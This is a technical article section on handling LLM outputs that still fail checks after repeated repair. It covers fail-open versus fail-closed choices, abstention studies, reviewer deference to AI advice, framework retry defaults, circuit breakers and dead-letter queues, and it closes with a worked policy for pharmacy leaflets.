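Some checkers report part of this diagnosis themselves. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes an Amazon cloud service that translates a chatbot's answer into logical statements and tests them against a company's rules. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave. If the answer contradicts the rules, AWS recommends rewriting it. If the answer holds only under some conditions, the rewrite should state them, or the chatbot can ask which ones apply. Rewriting the answer can't help if the employee's statements contradict each other or the rules conflict with each other. In that case, the application should ask the employee to clarify, and if the problem persists, someone should review the rules.

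### Choosing what to return

| Action | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return the original | The draft was usable and the repair was optional | A known fault reaches the user |
| Return the best version so far | The checker is reliable and some violations clearly matter less than others | A lucky score wins |
| Remove the failing part | The part stands alone | The rest becomes misleading |
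| Deliver with the violations marked | The reader can judge the problem | The reader ignores the warning |
| Switch repairer or checker | The tests point to one of them | The pipeline keeps switching until something passes |
| Send to a person | The stakes justify the cost and the person can check the facts | Long queues and careless approval |
| Withhold | A faulty version is worse than none | The user gets no help |

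The last version is a poor default because when the budget runs out has nothing to do with quality. Whether the bridge summary ends up too long or missing a fact depends only on the cap. Every version has exactly one violation, so we can't choose between them by counting. The 54-word draft is the better choice because four extra words do less harm than the missing fact. When the violations are equally serious, the earliest version is the safest because it has had the fewest chances to pick up hidden faults.

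Choosing the highest-scoring version has a different problem, which is that the top score tends to overstate the version's quality. Suppose a loop produces six versions that are all worth 70 points out of 100, and the checker's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best score will average 76.3, although no version is better than 70. With 20 versions, it will average 79.3.

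If the versions differ in true quality, also with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of six will have an average score of 79.0 but an average true quality of 74.5. Choosing by score therefore improves quality by 4.5 points, although the score rises by 9. A pipeline that reports quality or applies a minimum score should rescore the chosen version with a fresh check. VRR-Guard reduces the same problem by requiring a large margin before it replaces a version.

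Removing the failing part can leave nonsense. In an example from Guardrails AI, a library for checking model output, the automatic fix turns the reply "damn you!" into "you!". Worse, the result may read well but be dangerous, for instance if the pipeline deletes a dose limit it couldn't verify and keeps the recommendation to take the drug. It is safer to show where something was removed. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two options, masking the failing part with a placeholder or replacing the whole reply with a set message.

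A second checker is useful for diagnosis, but the pipeline needs a rule, set in advance, for which verdict counts. If it stops as soon as any checker accepts, every extra checker gives a faulty version another chance to pass.

### Failing open and failing closed

A pipeline fails open if it delivers content that has not passed a check, and fails closed if it withholds it. Let q be the probability that the content is faulty, B the benefit of delivering a sound version and H the harm of delivering a faulty one. If withholding is worth zero, the pipeline should deliver when

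(1 − q) · B > q · H

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer by weighing the penalty for errors against the penalty for refusals.

For a style rule on a summary, H may be negative, because a summary that is four words too long is still useful. The pipeline should deliver it even if the violation is certain. For a safety rule on medical advice, H might be 100 times B, and the pipeline should withhold the advice unless the probability of a fault is below about 1 per cent. Withholding can also do harm, since someone who asks about chest pain and gets an empty reply may wait too long to seek help. When the pipeline withholds medical advice, it should instead send a fixed, clinician-approved message that tells the reader where to get help.

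The same choice arises when a check does not run, and some services fail open by default. According to Microsoft's documentation in November 2025, a request completes without filtering if the Azure content filter is down or too slow. The response carries the normal success code, and only an error message inside it shows that the filter did not run. With AWS's reasoning checks, some types of request succeed without any check or error if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, and the only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. A pipeline should therefore record "did not run" as a separate verdict and never count it as a pass.

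### What abstention costs

Researchers who study abstention, or declining to answer, measure coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods at the same coverage.

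*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) made such a comparison with small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the 80 per cent of questions on which it was most confident. Of those answers, 36.9 per cent were wrong when confidence came from the average likelihood of the answer's words, and 27.1 per cent were wrong when the model checked its own answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate less, from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent, and a simpler score based on total likelihood lowered it further, to 37.5 per cent.

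Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested abstention on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. An agent made 20 repair attempts per bug. One model read only the bug report and predicted whether the agent would succeed. Another judged each finished patch, and the pipeline showed developers only patches that passed. The last column assumes that developers see one patch per bug:

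| Filter | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is correct | Correct patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | about 20 |
| Prediction from the bug report | 39 | 21% | about 8 |
| Prediction, then a yes-or-no verdict on the patch | 33 | 29% | about 10 |
| Prediction, then the top quarter of patches by score | 25 | 35% | about 9 |
| Prediction, then the top tenth | 12 | 53% | about 6 |

The strictest filter lets a developer find a correct patch in about two reviews instead of nine, but it loses roughly two thirds of the correct patches. Most of that loss comes from predicting, from the bug report alone, whether the agent can fix the bug. The published rates imply that this step kept only 17 of the 47 bugs the agent could fix at least once in 20 attempts. The predictor was a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer one might do better. Still, judging a finished patch uses more information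 than judging a bug report, so a team that has the budget for repair attempts should be more reluctant to abstain before trying a repair than after seeing the patch.

When the patch judge read the agent's whole record, it accepted 64 per cent of wrong patches. That fell to 28 per cent when it instead first wrote down what a correct fix should do, then compared the patch and test results with that description.

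### Handing cases to people

Human review takes a lot of staff time even at modest failure rates. If a pipeline handles 10,000 items a day, 3 per cent reach the cap and each takes six minutes to review, review takes 30 hours a day, or about four full-time people. Cambronero and colleagues' percentile cut-offs help here because a team can set them to match the number of patches it has time to read.

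Reviewers also defer to machines. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers compare doctors' judgements with and without AI advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then revise their answers if they wished after seeing a model's answer with citations. Over 736 decisions, the advice led them to correct 110 of 215 wrong answers and change 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

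Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported the model. The groups are small and the researchers did not assign citations at random, but the difference is large.

Results vary widely between studies:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. AI advice led them to drop a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments and to correct a wrong one in 29, so it did net harm. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors larger.
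- In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations. The system was wrong in just 120 of them, which left few chances to mislead anyone.
- *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

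A queue of failed repairs probably resembles the mammography experiment more than the lung trial. The mammography researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and items that reach the cap are also wrong much more often than ordinary output.

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer is sensible but not enough to prevent deference, which occurred in Chanda and colleagues' study even though the physicians judged first. It should also help to give reviewers the original, the failed requirement and the source material, but not the model's defence of its latest version. A team can measure deference by occasionally adding items with known faults to the queue and counting how many of those items the reviewers approve.

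### What common frameworks do by default

Most software for checking model output stops with an error when its retries run out, and leaves the rest to the developer.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, allows one retry by default and then raises an `UnexpectedModelBehavior` error. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, each tool has its own retry counter, which resets to zero whenever the tool succeeds. A tool that alternates between failure and success can therefore fail any number of times without exceeding the limit of one retry. If the model invents a tool name, that name gets its own counter too. Because these per-tool limits don't cap the total number of retries, a pipeline also needs a limit on the whole run.

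Instructor, a library that makes models return data in a fixed format, raises an error that contains every failed attempt, which is useful for diagnosis. The sample code in Instructor's *Error Handling* is less careful. One example logs the error and returns nothing, so later code has to distinguish "no data" from "repair failed". Another retries after a validation error with a looser format that accepts any text where the original required a whole number. The output may then pass because the pipeline has dropped the requirement.

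Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes the responses a developer can choose for each check, including logging the failure and continuing, asking the model again, removing the failing field, returning nothing or raising an error. It recommends raising an error in complex applications, so the developer can handle different failures differently. AWS leaves the decision to the application, but recommends setting a limit of two to five rewrites and then returning either the best response with a warning or a default message.

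Raising an error makes the pipeline fail closed only if the surrounding program handles the error properly. A single line of code that catches the error and returns the latest draft makes the pipeline fail open.

### Circuit breakers and queues for failed items

*Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains a pattern, popularised by Michael Nygard, for handling repeated failure in distributed systems. A program counts failed calls to another service. After a set number, five in the example, it stops calling and returns an error immediately. After a pause, it allows one trial call and resumes normal operation if that succeeds.

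A circuit breaker is useful when the checker is down or when a faulty new rule starts rejecting everything. It should track the failure rate, because a count of consecutive failures reacts slowly. If half of all items start to fail, five failures in a row will take 62 items on average to occur, whereas the failure rate over the last 20 items would show the problem much sooner. Each rule should have its own breaker, so that one bad rule doesn't stop the others.

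The analogy fails for content that the repairer cannot fix. Waiting may help an overloaded server recover, but it won't resolve a contradictory set of requirements. Microsoft's *Exponential backoff and circuit breaker for Service Bus-triggered Azure Functions* (2026) advises separating temporary errors from validation failures. A pipeline should wait and retry if the checker times out, but move the item elsewhere if the checker has clearly rejected it and no repair attempts remain.

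That other place is usually a dead-letter queue, which stores failed items for inspection. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* describes how engineers can look for the cause there and send items back once they have fixed it. Four details matter for repair loops:

- The default limit is too high. According to AWS's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?*, a message moves to the queue after more than ten deliveries. If each delivery starts a new loop with a cap of three, that allows 30 repairs.
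- In a standard queue, the storage period runs from the item's first arrival in the original queue. An item that spends a day there has only three days left of a four-day period.
- Setting one item aside can break the sequence. AWS gives the example of a list of video edits, where each edit changes the context of the next. The same applies to a report whose fourth chapter relies on a failed third one.
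- Some sample code loses items. In several of Microsoft's examples, the program marks a message as complete after three retries, which deletes it from the queue without storing it anywhere else.

Fallbacks can also cause failures. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson describes an outage from around 2001. Amazon's web servers looked up shipping times in local caches and queried the main database if a cache failed. When all the caches failed at about the same time, the queries locked up the database, which took down the website and halted every fulfilment centre in the world. A pipeline that sends failed items to a larger model or to reviewers could fail in the same way if its checker suddenly rejects everything. Gabrielson recommends using any essential fallback regularly, so that it doesn't run for the first time in an emergency.

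### A worked policy

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a model write short medicine leaflets from official labels. The leaflets must meet safety, factual and style rules, and the check-and-repair loop can run for at most three rounds.

| | Safety | Facts | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | No dose above the label's maximum | Every figure matches the label | At most 150 words |
| The check does not run | Hold the leaflet and retry | Hold the leaflet and retry | Deliver |
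| The violation remains at the cap | Withhold, show the official label and a pharmacist's number, and send to a pharmacist | Remove the claim if the leaflet is safe and complete without it, otherwise send to a pharmacist | Deliver the best version |

When a leaflet reaches the cap, the pipeline follows these steps:

1. Rerun the failed checks on the original and on the latest version. For safety rules, a single rejection counts as a rejection, even if another run accepts the text.
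2. If two requirements have alternated, put both in one report and allow one more repair. Otherwise, allow one fresh start from the label.
3. If violations remain, choose among all the saved versions by safety violations first, then factual ones, then style. If versions tie, take the earliest.
4. Run all the safety and factual checks again on the chosen version, including after any removal, and then apply the table.

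For example, a leaflet might alternate between a 162-word version that exceeds the length limit and a shorter one that omits a warning about liver disease. If the joint repair also fails, the pipeline delivers the 162-word version, because the length limit is a style rule and only style rules may be broken. If a leaflet allows eight tablets a day but the label allows six, the pipeline withholds the leaflet, however well it scores on everything else.

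If more than ten of the last 50 leaflets reach the repair cap on a rule, a circuit breaker stops repairs for that rule and alerts whoever maintains the rule. While repairs are stopped, leaflets that fail a safety or factual rule go to the failed-item queue, and readers see the official label instead. Each week, the pipeline also sends a few ordinary leaflets to the pharmacists to keep the review route working and to show how often the checks miss a fault.

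The log should let someone reconstruct each decision. It builds on the audit record that AWS recommends:

- the time, an identifier for the leaflet, and the versions of the label, model, prompt and rules
- the text of every draft, with the findings and repair prompt that led to it
- every verdict on every requirement, with "did not run" as a possible value
- the suspected cause of failure, the action taken and the cost
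- the pharmacist's decision, the time it took, and whether the rejected leaflet turned out to be sound

The last entry gives the team a false rejection rate for each rule among the leaflets that reached the cap. If the pharmacists approve most of the leaflets that one rule held back, the team should correct that rule before paying for more rounds of repair.
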